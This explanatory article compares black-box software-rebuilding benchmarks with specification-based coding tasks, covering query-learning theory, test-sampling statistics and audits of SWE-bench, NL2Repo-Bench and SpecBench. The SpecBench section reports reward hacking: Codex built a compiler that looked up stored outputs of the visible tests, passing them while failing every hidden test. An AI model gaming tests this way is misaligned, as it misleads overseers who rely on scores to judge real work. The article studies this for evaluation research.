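# Rebuilding software from its observed behaviour as a test of language models, compared with coding from a specification

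## Three ways to set a model a programming task

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs as well as prose. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Programming benchmarks differ in how they show the model what program to write. Many supply a written description. Some supply a finished program that the model can run but not read, and ask for new code that behaves the same way. Others supply a finished program and let the model look inside it. These tasks call for different work, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another.

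### Programs, executables and tests

Programmers write a program as text in a language such as C or Python. This text is the program's source code. The lines below come from `fold`, a small command that breaks long lines of text into shorter ones, in an older version from FreeBSD, a free operating system:

```
if ((width = atoi(optarg)) <= 0) {
    errx(1, "illegal width value");
}
```

These lines convert the line width that the user typed into a number, and stop the program with an error message if the number is zero or less. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into machine code, which is a long string of numbers that encode very small steps, such as adding two values or jumping to another place in the program. The resulting file is called the executable, or binary. Compilation discards the programmer's comments, and developers often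 strip out names such as `width`, so the executable still runs but is hard to read.

A user runs a command like `fold` by typing its name and some options, then gives it text and gets text back. The command also returns an exit code, a number other programs use to check whether it worked. Zero means success, and the `1` in the lines above means the width was bad.

A specification is a written statement of what a program must do, ranging from one sentence to a long technical standard. A test runs a program on one chosen input and checks the result. A behavioural test compares what the new program outputs or does with what an existing program, called the reference program, outputs or does. Benchmark designers often hide the grading tests, because a model that could see them might write code that handles those inputs and little else.

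A language model on its own only produces text. Developers therefore run it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and enforces limits on time and steps. A model that works step by step in this way is called an agent. It can write source code, compile it, read the error messages and try again.

### What the model gets and what counts as success

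In a specification task, the model receives a specification and writes a program to match. It may compile and run its own code within the task's limits, but it has no finished version to consult. It succeeds if the program does what the specification requires, which in practice means passing tests based on the specification.

In a rebuilding task, the model receives the executable of a reference program, usually with its user documentation. The model may run the executable on any input and observe the output, but may not look inside it. This is called black-box access, and each run is called a probe. The model then writes new source code that must reproduce the program's behaviour on hidden tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind, which lets the model choose the programming language and internal design.

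Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, write the score of a rebuilding task as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, let R be the reference program, C the model's candidate, and x₁ to xₘ the test inputs, where each input consists of the options typed and the text fed in. Then

pass rate = (1/m) × Σ [C(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match exactly and as 0 if they do not. The same notation brings out the difference from a specification task. A specification allows, for each input x, some set of acceptable outputs S(x), and a correct program only has to produce a member of that set. The set may be large. R(x) is a single output.

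In a binary-analysis task, the model again receives an executable, but it may inspect the machine code. A disassembler lists the machine instructions in a readable notation, and a decompiler turns them back into something like source code. The definition of success varies more here than in the other two tasks. A designer may ask for code that behaves like the original, for a close reconstruction of the original source code, or for an answer to a question about the program, such as where its security flaw is. Designers of rebuilding tasks have to block these tools. Yang and colleagues set the permissions on the executable so that the model can run the file but not read it. Chen and colleagues forbid disassemblers and decompilers, have an automated judge search the agent's command history for them, and score any run that used one as zero.

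### One command, set three ways

Suppose the whole specification is "Write a command that wraps text at N columns", where a column is the width of one ordinary character on the screen. A programmer could start at once but would soon face decisions that the specification leaves open. The table lists five of them and what FreeBSD's programmers chose.

| Open point | Choices that a specification task should accept | FreeBSD's choice, which a rebuild must copy |
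|---|---|---|
| A tab in the text | Count it as one column, or move on to the next tab stop | Move on to the next tab stop, one every eight columns |
| A word longer than N | Split it, or let it run past the edge | Split it |
| N equal to zero | Refuse, or leave the text unwrapped | Refuse, with one exception described below |
| Error message | Any wording that identifies the problem | "illegal width value", after the command's name |
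| Exit code after the error | Any number except zero | 1 |

A longer specification settles only some of these points. The official one for `fold`, the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *fold(1p)*, is part of a standard for Unix-like operating systems. It defines the tab stops and how long words are split. But it doesn't specify the result when the width is not a positive number, or the wording of error messages, and it requires only that the exit code be above zero when an error occurs. The GNU free software project's manual page for its own version, *fold*, likewise gives this exit code only as "nonzero".

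Programmers have used this freedom in different ways. If the user types an option that does not exist, FreeBSD's version returns exit code 1, while IBM documents exit code 2 for its own. BusyBox, a set of small Unix tools, includes a version adapted from MacKenzie's. It accepts only widths from 1 to 10,000, whereas FreeBSD's sets no such maximum. If the width is 4 and a line begins with a tab, the tab cannot fit because it takes up eight columns. FreeBSD's version prints an empty line before the tab, while the BusyBox version prints the tab straight away. POSIX leaves the behaviour undefined in this case, so it permits both results.

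The history of this problem suggests that even a more careful author could not close all the gaps. In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short specification for breaking text into lines, together with a program and a proof that the program was correct. Goodenough and Gerhart later found seven errors in the program, blamed them partly on the specification, and wrote a longer and more precise one. Bertrand Meyer examined their version in 1985 and found gaps and contradictions in it too, as The Morning Paper's *On formalism in specifications* (2016) recounts. For example, it required the output to correspond to the input up to the point of an error, but did not make clear whether that point was the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word. Meyer thought that adding more prose to close such gaps made specifications worse, and recommended mathematical notation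 for the fine points.

The tests for a specification task should check only behaviour that the specification determines. If the specification does not mention exit codes, a test that requires exit code 1 penalises a reasonable program because the model guessed wrong.

A rebuilding task can fairly require exit code 1, because the model can run the same command on the reference program and see the answer. Yang and colleagues make this argument for their own tests. But the model must then copy everything, including behaviour that nobody would put in a specification. In FreeBSD's older `fold`, for example, a user can give the width as `-w 0` or in an abbreviated form, `-0`, but the program checks the width only in the first form. With `-0` it accepts a width of zero and, given the word "cat", prints an empty line and then each letter on its own line. This is surely an oversight, yet a faithful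 rebuild has to reproduce it. The usage message does not list the abbreviated form, so a model would have to think of trying it, and no finite number of probes can rule out further surprises of this sort.

A program's behaviour, including its bugs, also changes between versions. The release notes from GNU (2026) for version 9.11 of its core tools list a fix to `fold`, which had been cutting off its output when it met a byte with the value 255 (0xFF in hexadecimal). A model that rebuilds the faulty version has to cut off the output too. According to a September 2025 comment on Red Hat Bugzilla's *coreutils-9.8 is available* (2025), GNU's `fold` had also gained the ability to handle characters longer than one byte, such as accented letters in the most common encoding. The correct way to wrap a French sentence therefore depends on which release the benchmark's designers compiled.

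Copying at this level of detail is hard for people too. The uutils project is rewriting GNU's core tools in Rust and counts any difference from GNU as a bug. Version 0.10 passed 645 of the 690 tests in GNU's test suite, according to Linuxiac's *Rust-Based uutils Coreutils 0.10 Reaches 93.5% GNU Compatibility*. The remaining differences can matter in practice. Bacher (2025), in the bug report *fold*, found that the Rust `fold` rejected a file because its text was not in the expected encoding, which stopped another program, gettext, from building.

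If the same command is set as a binary-analysis task, the model can examine the executable itself. The executable contains the words "illegal width value" as plain text. A model that follows the machine code for `-w` will find a comparison with zero, and a model that follows the code for `-0` can notice that the comparison is missing. BusyBox's limit of 10,000 appears in its executable as a number, whereas someone with black-box access would find that limit only by trying a very large width. The difficulty is in understanding long stretches of machine code rather than choosing good probes. This is hard even for a program of this size and quickly gets harder for larger ones.

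### Clean-room reimplementation

Companies divided up this work for legal reasons decades before language models existed. IBM built its 1981 Personal Computer mostly from off-the-shelf parts. The main exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), the built-in software that starts the machine and connects programs to the hardware. Rivals needed a BIOS that behaved identically, or programs written for the IBM machine would not run on theirs. IBM had printed the source code in a manual, but copyright law forbade copying it. Compaq used a method now known as clean-room reimplementation, which co-founder Rod Canion described in the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*. One programmer read IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. A second programmer, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from that specification. Phoenix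 Technologies did the same in 1983 and 1984 and licensed the result to other manufacturers, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. A former Phoenix employee recalled on classiccmp (2004), a discussion list about old computers, that the company looked for programmers who had never written code for the IBM machine's family of processors.

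Compaq's work was only partly like a rebuilding task, because the people who studied the BIOS could read its source code instead of inferring its behaviour from outside. The second programmer's job, however, was fully a specification task. Compaq judged the result by whether existing IBM PC software ran on it, which is much like a behavioural test.

In a rebuilding task, the model must both find out what the program does and write the code, but the hidden tests grade only the end product. A failed test therefore doesn't show which part went wrong. Suppose the model's version of `fold` returns exit code 2 for a width of zero, where the reference program returns 1. The same test fails whether the model never tried a width of zero or tried it, saw the 1, and then wrote faulty code.

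Some failures fall in between. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that was rebuilding gomplate, a program for filling in text templates. By its fourth step the agent had the full list of gomplate's groups of functions. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left them out of its code, so 126 tests failed. Chen and colleagues found the cause by reading the record of the run, and could not have found it from the pass rate alone. To separate the two jobs across many programs, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed, for instance by giving the model a full specification of a program it has failed to rebuild.

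## What running a program can reveal: the theory

A model in a rebuilding task learns what the reference program does by running it. Computer scientists studied the most anyone could learn this way long before language models existed. Much of their work concerns finite-state machines, which are far simpler than real software. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it to a state and may produce an output. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

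### Experiments on a sealed machine

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) began this line of work. Moore imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs to a machine and watch its outputs but cannot open it. He proved that for any such experiment, however long, some other machine would produce the same outputs but behave differently on an input the experimenter did not try. One such machine is a copy of the original with an added counter that changes its behaviour once the experiment is over.

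The counter needs extra states, so an experimenter who knows an upper limit on the number of states can identify the machine with a finite experiment, though its length may grow exponentially with that limit. Fritz Vaandrager describes the problem as "inherently exponential" in a 2017 review, which D'Souza (2020) reproduces in part in *Model Learning*.

In a 1967 paper (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can achieve if it never has to stop. The learner tries to identify an unknown language, meaning a set of strings. At each step it receives one piece of information and makes a guess. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are the same and correct. Gold compared two sources of information, a "text", which lists only strings that belong to the language, and an "informant", which states for each string whether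 it belongs. An informant is enough to learn the context-sensitive languages, a very large class, but a text is not enough even for the regular languages, those that finite-state machines can recognise. A learner that sees only members cannot discover that its guess is too broad, because no member contradicts it.

With an informant, the learner can go through all candidate languages in a fixed order and always guess the first one that fits everything so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one is eventually refuted by some string. But the learner never knows when it has reached the right one, because a wrong guess that has not yet been refuted also fits everything so far.

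Black-box access is much like having an informant, since a program responds to any input, including invalid ones. The worked examples in a user manual are closer to a text, because they mostly show what the program accepts. A model that relied on them alone would learn little about what the program rejects.

### Membership queries, equivalence queries and L*

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner that can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a chosen string belongs to the language. For a program, this means running it on one chosen input. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

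Angluin's algorithm, L*, combines the two. If adding the same ending to two inputs produces different answers, those inputs must have left the machine in different states. The learner therefore collects inputs that lead to different states, and endings that distinguish those states.

Suppose the hidden program reads a string of `a`s and `b`s and prints "yes" if the string contains `ab` and "no" otherwise. The learner knows only the two letters. The steps below follow the version of L* in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, which adds less to the table after each counterexample than Angluin's original.

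1. The learner runs the empty input, `a` and `b`. The answer is "no" each time, so it has no evidence of more than one state. Its hypothesis is a one-state machine that always prints "no".
2. It makes an equivalence query. The teacher replies that the hypothesis is wrong and gives the counterexample `ab`.
3. The learner looks for the place where the hypothesis went astray. The hypothesis treats the machine as unchanged after an `a`, in which case `ab` and `b` should get the same answer. They do not. So `a` leads to a second state, and the ending `b` tells it apart from the starting state.
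4. The learner now tries every known state, and every one-letter step from it, both with and without the ending `b`. The results for `ab` match neither known state, so `ab` leads to a third. The steps from there, `aba` and `abb`, lead to nothing new.
5. Every step now leads to a known state, so the learner can draw the whole machine. It makes another equivalence query, and the teacher confirms the hypothesis.

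| Input | Answer | Answer with `b` added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | 1 |
| `a` | no | yes | 2 |
| `ab` | yes | yes | 3 |
| `b` | no | no | 1 |
| `aa` | no | yes | 2 |
| `aba` | yes | yes | 3 |
| `abb` | yes | yes | 3 |

The rows give all the connections. From state 1, for example, an `a` leads to state 2 and a `b` leads back to state 1. The learner needed 11 different probes and two equivalence queries.

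The number of queries and probes stays moderate for larger machines. If the target has m states, the alphabet has k letters and the longest counterexample has n letters, the learner makes at most m equivalence queries, fills at most m²(1 + k) table entries and uses about m log n further probes on the counterexamples. A machine with ten states that reads the 26 lowercase letters requires at most 2,700 table entries.

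In a rebuilding task, the model can make only membership queries. It can run the executable on any input, but it cannot ask where its draft is wrong. The nearest substitute is to run the draft and the reference program on the same inputs and compare the results. Vaandrager describes the same approach for real devices, where a testing tool stands in for the teacher. The hypothesis is wrong if any test shows a difference, and otherwise the learner treats it as right without being sure. MirrorCode, another benchmark of rebuilding tasks, provides example tests that partly supply the missing feedback, since each test the draft fails is a counterexample.

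A learner could be certain of its hypothesis if it knew a limit on the program's number of states. If two machines with at most n states each differ, they differ on some input shorter than 2n letters. A learner that knew the program above had at most three states could therefore have confirmed its final hypothesis by running all 63 strings of up to five letters. With ten states and 26 letters, the same check would require running every string of up to 19 letters, which is far too many.

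Methods of this kind work on small real systems. One team in Vaandrager's review learned models of European bank cards with between 855 and 1,696 queries per card, including tests, and the models had only four to eight states. Another group, at Philips, was replacing old software that starts up and shuts down a medical X-ray system. This was close to a rebuilding task, because the new version had to behave exactly like the old one. The group learned a model of each version and compared the two models automatically. Whenever the models differed, they ran the relevant input on both programs to see whether the programs also differed or one of the models was wrong. This revealed faults in both the old and the new software.

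### A password among 209 billion candidates

Without equivalence queries, even a tiny program can be too hard for any learner to work out. For example, a program might print "yes" for one string of eight lowercase letters and "no" for every other input. There are 26⁸ such strings, or about 209 billion, and each failed probe rules out only one of them.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, made this argument exact for strings of zeros and ones. An adversary who has not fixed the secret string in advance can answer "no" as long as more than one candidate is left. These answers never contradict each other, so in the worst case the learner must eliminate every candidate but one. For the eight-letter password, a learner making a thousand probes a second would need about 6.6 years.

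The finite-state version of this program has only ten states, so L* would learn it with fewer than 3,000 probes if it also had equivalence queries and short counterexamples. If the learner proposes "this program always prints no", the only possible counterexample is the password, so a single equivalence query reveals it. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, states the general result that no method using only membership queries can learn every finite-state machine in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the machine's size. This holds even if the learner knows a limit on the size. Angluin also proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough, so the efficiency of L* depends on having both kinds of query.

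### Why real programs are easier to learn

These are worst-case results, and programmers seldom try to hide what their software does. Many command-line options are still passwords in the technical sense. A program with a `--compress` option behaves differently when the user types that particular eight-letter word. A learner that tried random letters would almost certainly never find the word, but one line of the program's help text reveals it. Yang and colleagues point out that the model in their own benchmark does not probe blindly, because the documentation and help output list the available options and subcommands.

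Real programs also tend to give more informative answers than "yes" or "no". Programs that read structured text, for example, often report where an error occurs. If the password program reported the position of the first wrong letter, the learner could find the letters one at a time, with at most 26 tries for each, and would need no more than 208 probes instead of 209 billion.

Many inputs are interchangeable too. A program that wraps text treats `cat` and `dog` alike, so a language model can test just one short word. Researchers who learn models of real devices use the same idea. They place software called a mapper between the learner and the device to group many concrete inputs into a few abstract ones, so that a small state machine can describe the behaviour. The grouping can be wrong, however, and a mapper that treated all options for setting a width alike would miss the `-0` flaw in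 FreeBSD's old `fold`.

Knowledge of similar programs reduces the work further. A model that recognises `fold` from its manual page can already predict most of its behaviour and can use its probes on the points where versions differ. If a width of 20,000 produces an error, the program may well be BusyBox's version, whose limit is 10,000. If an unknown option returns exit code 2 rather than 1, the program resembles IBM's version more than FreeBSD's. Formally, the model has replaced an enormous set of candidates with a short list, and each probe can eliminate a large part of it. The theorems still apply, though. If the true program is not on the list, the model may settle on the closest candidate and stop searching.

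### No general procedure can compare two programs

Even with the source code of both programs, a grader has no general way to avoid sampling, because no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve it.

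For any program P and input x, we can write a program A that ignores its own input, runs P on x with the output switched off, and then prints "done". We can also write a program B that prints "done" straight away. A and B behave identically exactly when P finishes on x. A procedure that could decide whether any two programs behave identically would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

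The theorem rules out a universal equivalence checker that a benchmark could apply to any program a model submits. A proof that two particular programs are equivalent may still be possible. The Philips engineers were able to compare their learned models by computer because those models were small. Real computers also have limited memory, which makes them finite-state machines, so whether two programs are equivalent on a real machine is computable in principle. This is little help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states.

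It is easier to show that two programs differ than that they are equivalent. Running two programs that always finish on every possible input, in order, will eventually reveal a difference if one exists, but finding none so far does not prove that they are equivalent.

### What a finite set of tests can show

Graders therefore use tests instead. A failed behavioural test proves that the rebuild differs from the reference program on that input, provided the reference program gives the same output every time. A passed test shows only that the two programs agree on that input, so the number of differences a test suite finds is a lower bound on the total.

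A simple calculation gives a sense of how many it may miss. Suppose the rebuild behaves wrongly on a fraction p of all inputs, and the grader picks n inputs at random, each independently of the others. One test misses the problem with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Angluin's 1988 paper uses the same expression to show that random tests can stand in for equivalence queries if the learner will accept a hypothesis that is very probably almost right. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has a median of 770 tests per task. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 would escape all 770 with probability 0.999⁷⁷⁰, or about 46%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 tests.

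The formula also gives the chance that a model's program solves a task, if a task counts as solved only when every test passes. A program that handles each test correctly with probability 99.9% has about a 46% chance of passing them all. At 99% per test, the chance drops to about 0.04%.

The chance of a perfect score depends just as much on the number of tests. Yang and colleagues' suites range from 224 to 14,645 tests, so under the same assumptions that chance differs greatly between them.

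| Chance of passing each test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | about 1 in 2.3 million |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

A scoring rule that requires a program to pass 95% of tests, instead of all of them, allows 38 failures out of 770. A program that is right 99% of the time fails about eight on average, so it would usually pass.

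Real tests are neither random nor independent, so these percentages are illustrations rather than predictions. Yang and colleagues had an agent write tests for parts of the source code that earlier tests had not reached. Such tests can catch a fault in a rarely used option that random inputs would almost never trigger. But they include only the cases the agent thinks of, and a test can run a line of code without trying every value that could make it fail.

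Failures also come in clusters. The agent that left six groups of functions out of its copy of gomplate failed 126 tests because of that one omission. Clustering makes perfect scores more likely than the formula implies. If 770 tests formed 77 groups of ten, and all the tests in a group passed or failed together, a program with 99% reliability per test would have a 46% chance of a perfect score instead of 0.04%. But the suite would provide only as much information as 77 independent tests, and would miss more faults.

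### What the code gives away

A model that may read the executable can learn more than one that may only run it. If the password program compares its input with a stored string, a disassembler will display that string. A careful programmer could instead store a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of the password that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A model reading the executable would still learn that a secret input exists, while a model with only black-box access would have no sign of it.

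An obfuscator is a tool that rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever someone could efficiently work out from the rewritten code, they could also work out by running the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 conference paper) that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

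The proof uses two long random strings, α and β. Program C, a password program, prints β if its input is α and zeros for every other input. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs that code on α, and prints 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of both programs can feed C to D and get a 1. Obfuscation cannot prevent this, because the rewritten programs must still behave as before. Someone with only black-box access has no code of C to feed in, so to get anything but zeros out of either program, they would have to guess α or write a program that happens to turn α into β. They have practically no chance of doing either, so they cannot tell C apart from a program that always prints zeros. Barak and colleagues extend the result to single programs by joining C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them.

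They also constructed a family of programs for which the gap between having the code and only being able to run it is as wide as possible. A reader can quickly reconstruct the original source code from any working version of such a program, however scrambled, but no efficient method can do so from black-box access, except with negligible probability.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and their theorem does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation that still make code hard to read. They also note that having the code gives no advantage when someone can learn a program exactly by running it, because that person can then write working code without help. Binary analysis can therefore reveal more than rebuilding only when probes cannot fully reveal the program, as with well-hidden special cases. The limit on comparing programs applies even to someone who has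 the source code of both.

### Where a specification leaves the model guessing

With a good specification, the model does not have to search for hidden behaviour. The sentence "tab stops fall every eight columns" defines how the program handles tabs for infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of probes can establish with certainty. If the specification mentions the password, the model writes it into the program.

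The difficulty lies in what the text omits or leaves ambiguous. The one-sentence specification of `fold` left five points open. Even if each had only two equally likely answers, and the tests required FreeBSD's, a model that guessed would have only a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five.

Extra computing time does not fill such a gap, because only the specification's author knows the missing information. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this fault in the benchmark SWE-bench, where some tests check for things that the task description does not mention. A specification can also require too much. If two of its sentences contradict each other about some input x, the set of acceptable outputs S(x) is empty and no program can be correct.

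## Benchmarks that start from a written specification

### From single functions to whole libraries

In 2021, a typical specification task was to write a single function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 such tasks. The model receives the function's name and inputs, along with a short description of what it should do. It then writes the code, which must pass a set of tests, 7.7 on average. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their models on much of GitHub, a code-sharing website that already held solutions to many existing problems. By 2024, the leading models solved about 90% of HumanEval, so it no longer separated them well.

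SWE-bench (2023) tests models on changes to existing software, using tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and has to change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. Some of these tests rejected correct changes, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks and kept the 500 that passed. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

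By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and rising slowly. In February OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks (about 82). OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

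The two problems are connected, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that nobody could pass by reasoning alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled its name and roughly when the project added it.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score no more than about 84%. Yet *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores of about 96% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model must therefore have passed at least 60 of the faulty tasks, either from memory or by guessing what the tests checked for.

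OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

*Commit0* (2024) extended specification tasks to whole libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to use. It took 54 Python libraries and deleted the function bodies, leaving a skeleton of signatures and short descriptions. The model gets this skeleton and the library's documentation. While it works, it can run the tests, check its code for common errors, and see which lines each test reaches. According to the summary in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), agents passed some of the tests but could not fully reconstruct the libraries,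 and feedback from running the code helped them considerably. Designers of later benchmarks objected that the skeleton gave the model too much of the library's structure, and had it start from an empty folder instead.

### NL2Repo-Bench: a library from one document

Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, chose 104 Python libraries of between 300 and 120,000 lines. For each one the model receives a single document and an empty folder, and has to produce a library that a user could install. The documents average 18,800 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. Each has up to four parts:

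- a description of the project's purpose and main functions
- a list of the other libraries it needs, and its directory structure
- a guide to its functions and classes (bundles of related functions and data), with their inputs, outputs and behaviour
- worked examples for some of the most important functions

The designers say that their benchmark, unlike Commit0, has "no scaffolding or signatures". The model starts without any code and has to create the files itself, but the document prescribes most of the same structure in words. The annotators who wrote the documents had instructions to include a complete layout of the library's files, except for its tests. They also ran a tool that extracted every function and class with its signature and location, and then described each one.

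This detail is necessary because the graders run the library's original tests, which its developers wrote and which call its functions by name. A model that chose different names would fail even if its code worked. The score is the share of tests passed, averaged over the 104 libraries.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best original score, 40.2%. It passed 51.8% of the tests on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those of 4,000 lines or more. No model passed every test for more than five libraries. Some common errors, such as leaving out a file that Python needs to recognise a folder as part of a library, had little to do with the logic of the code. GPT-5 scored only 21.7%, largely because it tended to stop and wait for a user's reply. In 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished.

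In another experiment, the designers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the grading tests. Its score rose to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Some of the original failures therefore came from requirements the model had missed or could not find in the document. But about 40% of the tests still failed even when the model could read them, so unclear requirements were only part of the difficulty.

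Scores have risen a good deal since then. The averages for the four newer models below come from *From Repositories to Training Environments*. The counts of complete successes come from a separate experiment in *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which ran each model once without internet access.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Libraries passing every test, out of 104 |
|---|---|---|
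| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original paper) | 40.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1% | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3% | 23 |

Complete successes are rare even when the average pass rate is high. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more tests on average than GPT-5.5 but completed five fewer libraries, a difference that could be due to chance in one run.

Ding, Bi and colleagues suspect that faulty tasks lower the figures in the second column. In their own benchmark, E2E-SWE, models also build whole projects from a written specification, but they wrote new tests and specifications for all 186 tasks and checked that the two matched. The original projects are larger than those in NL2Repo-Bench, with a median of 7,360 lines, but Claude Opus 5 passed every test on 67.7% of the tasks, compared with 22% on NL2Repo-Bench. This makes it hard to attribute the low figures to project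 size. However, the benchmarks differ in other ways too, including the number of tests per task, so the comparison doesn't show how many NL2Repo-Bench tasks are unfair.

Training on this kind of task also raises the score. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes an automated method for turning existing projects into similar exercises. After training on 5,577 of them, a fairly small model improved from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, scoring higher than GPT-5.5. It gained only 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points on four other coding benchmarks, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to building a Python library from a document.

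### SpecBench: separate features and combined features

NL2Repo-Bench normally hides all its tests, but programmers often have some tests to run as they work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives models some tests to run too, and measures how far the resulting code suits only those tests.

The 30 tasks range from a program that reads the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the designers' version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The model receives a specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 tests it can run while it works. The program is then graded on an average of 93 hidden tests.

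Most visible tests check one feature, while the hidden tests mainly combine features. In a database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows, and another filters the groups. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification already requires the features to work together, so a correct program should pass both sets. The main measure is the difference:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

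Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden test scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under three different methods of revising its programs. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but every model had one. More rounds of revision did not reliably help.

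The gap also grows with the size of the program. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed results put the increase at about 27 points and apply it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. Going from 5,000 lines to 50,000 would therefore add about 27 points to the gap in the worst runs, but not necessarily in a typical one. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

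The most extreme case came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and recorded what they printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line compiler that stored these outputs in a table. Given a program, this compiler looked up the matching entry and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

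Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the run kept the version that scored best on the visible tests, which was the table. A human supervisor who saw only the visible scores would have made the same choice.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often the agent wrote each feature separately and never built the parts they needed to share. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code for grouping rows, for instance, could not find columns from a joined table.

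"Reward hacking" is a questionable name for that kind of failure, because an honest programmer who ran out of time or skill could leave the same faults. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, to see whether this would close the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, so in that case the agent could do the work but had not been prompted to. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, and on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. The gap therefore measures a mixture of cheating, neglect of untested requirements and difficulty, and its size alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

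### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

A good test accepts every result that the specification allows and rejects all others. A test that is too strict rejects some acceptable results and makes models look worse than they are, while one that is too lenient accepts some wrong results and makes them look better.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified includes a clear example of an over-strict test. The task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user asked for it to read type hints, the notes that programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The original change added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests load this function by name, but the task description never mentions it. If a model solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

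OpenAI found tests that enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one description for the mathematics library SymPy covers a single bug, but the tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once. Both problems arise because programmers write such tests to check their own change, not to judge someone else's solution.

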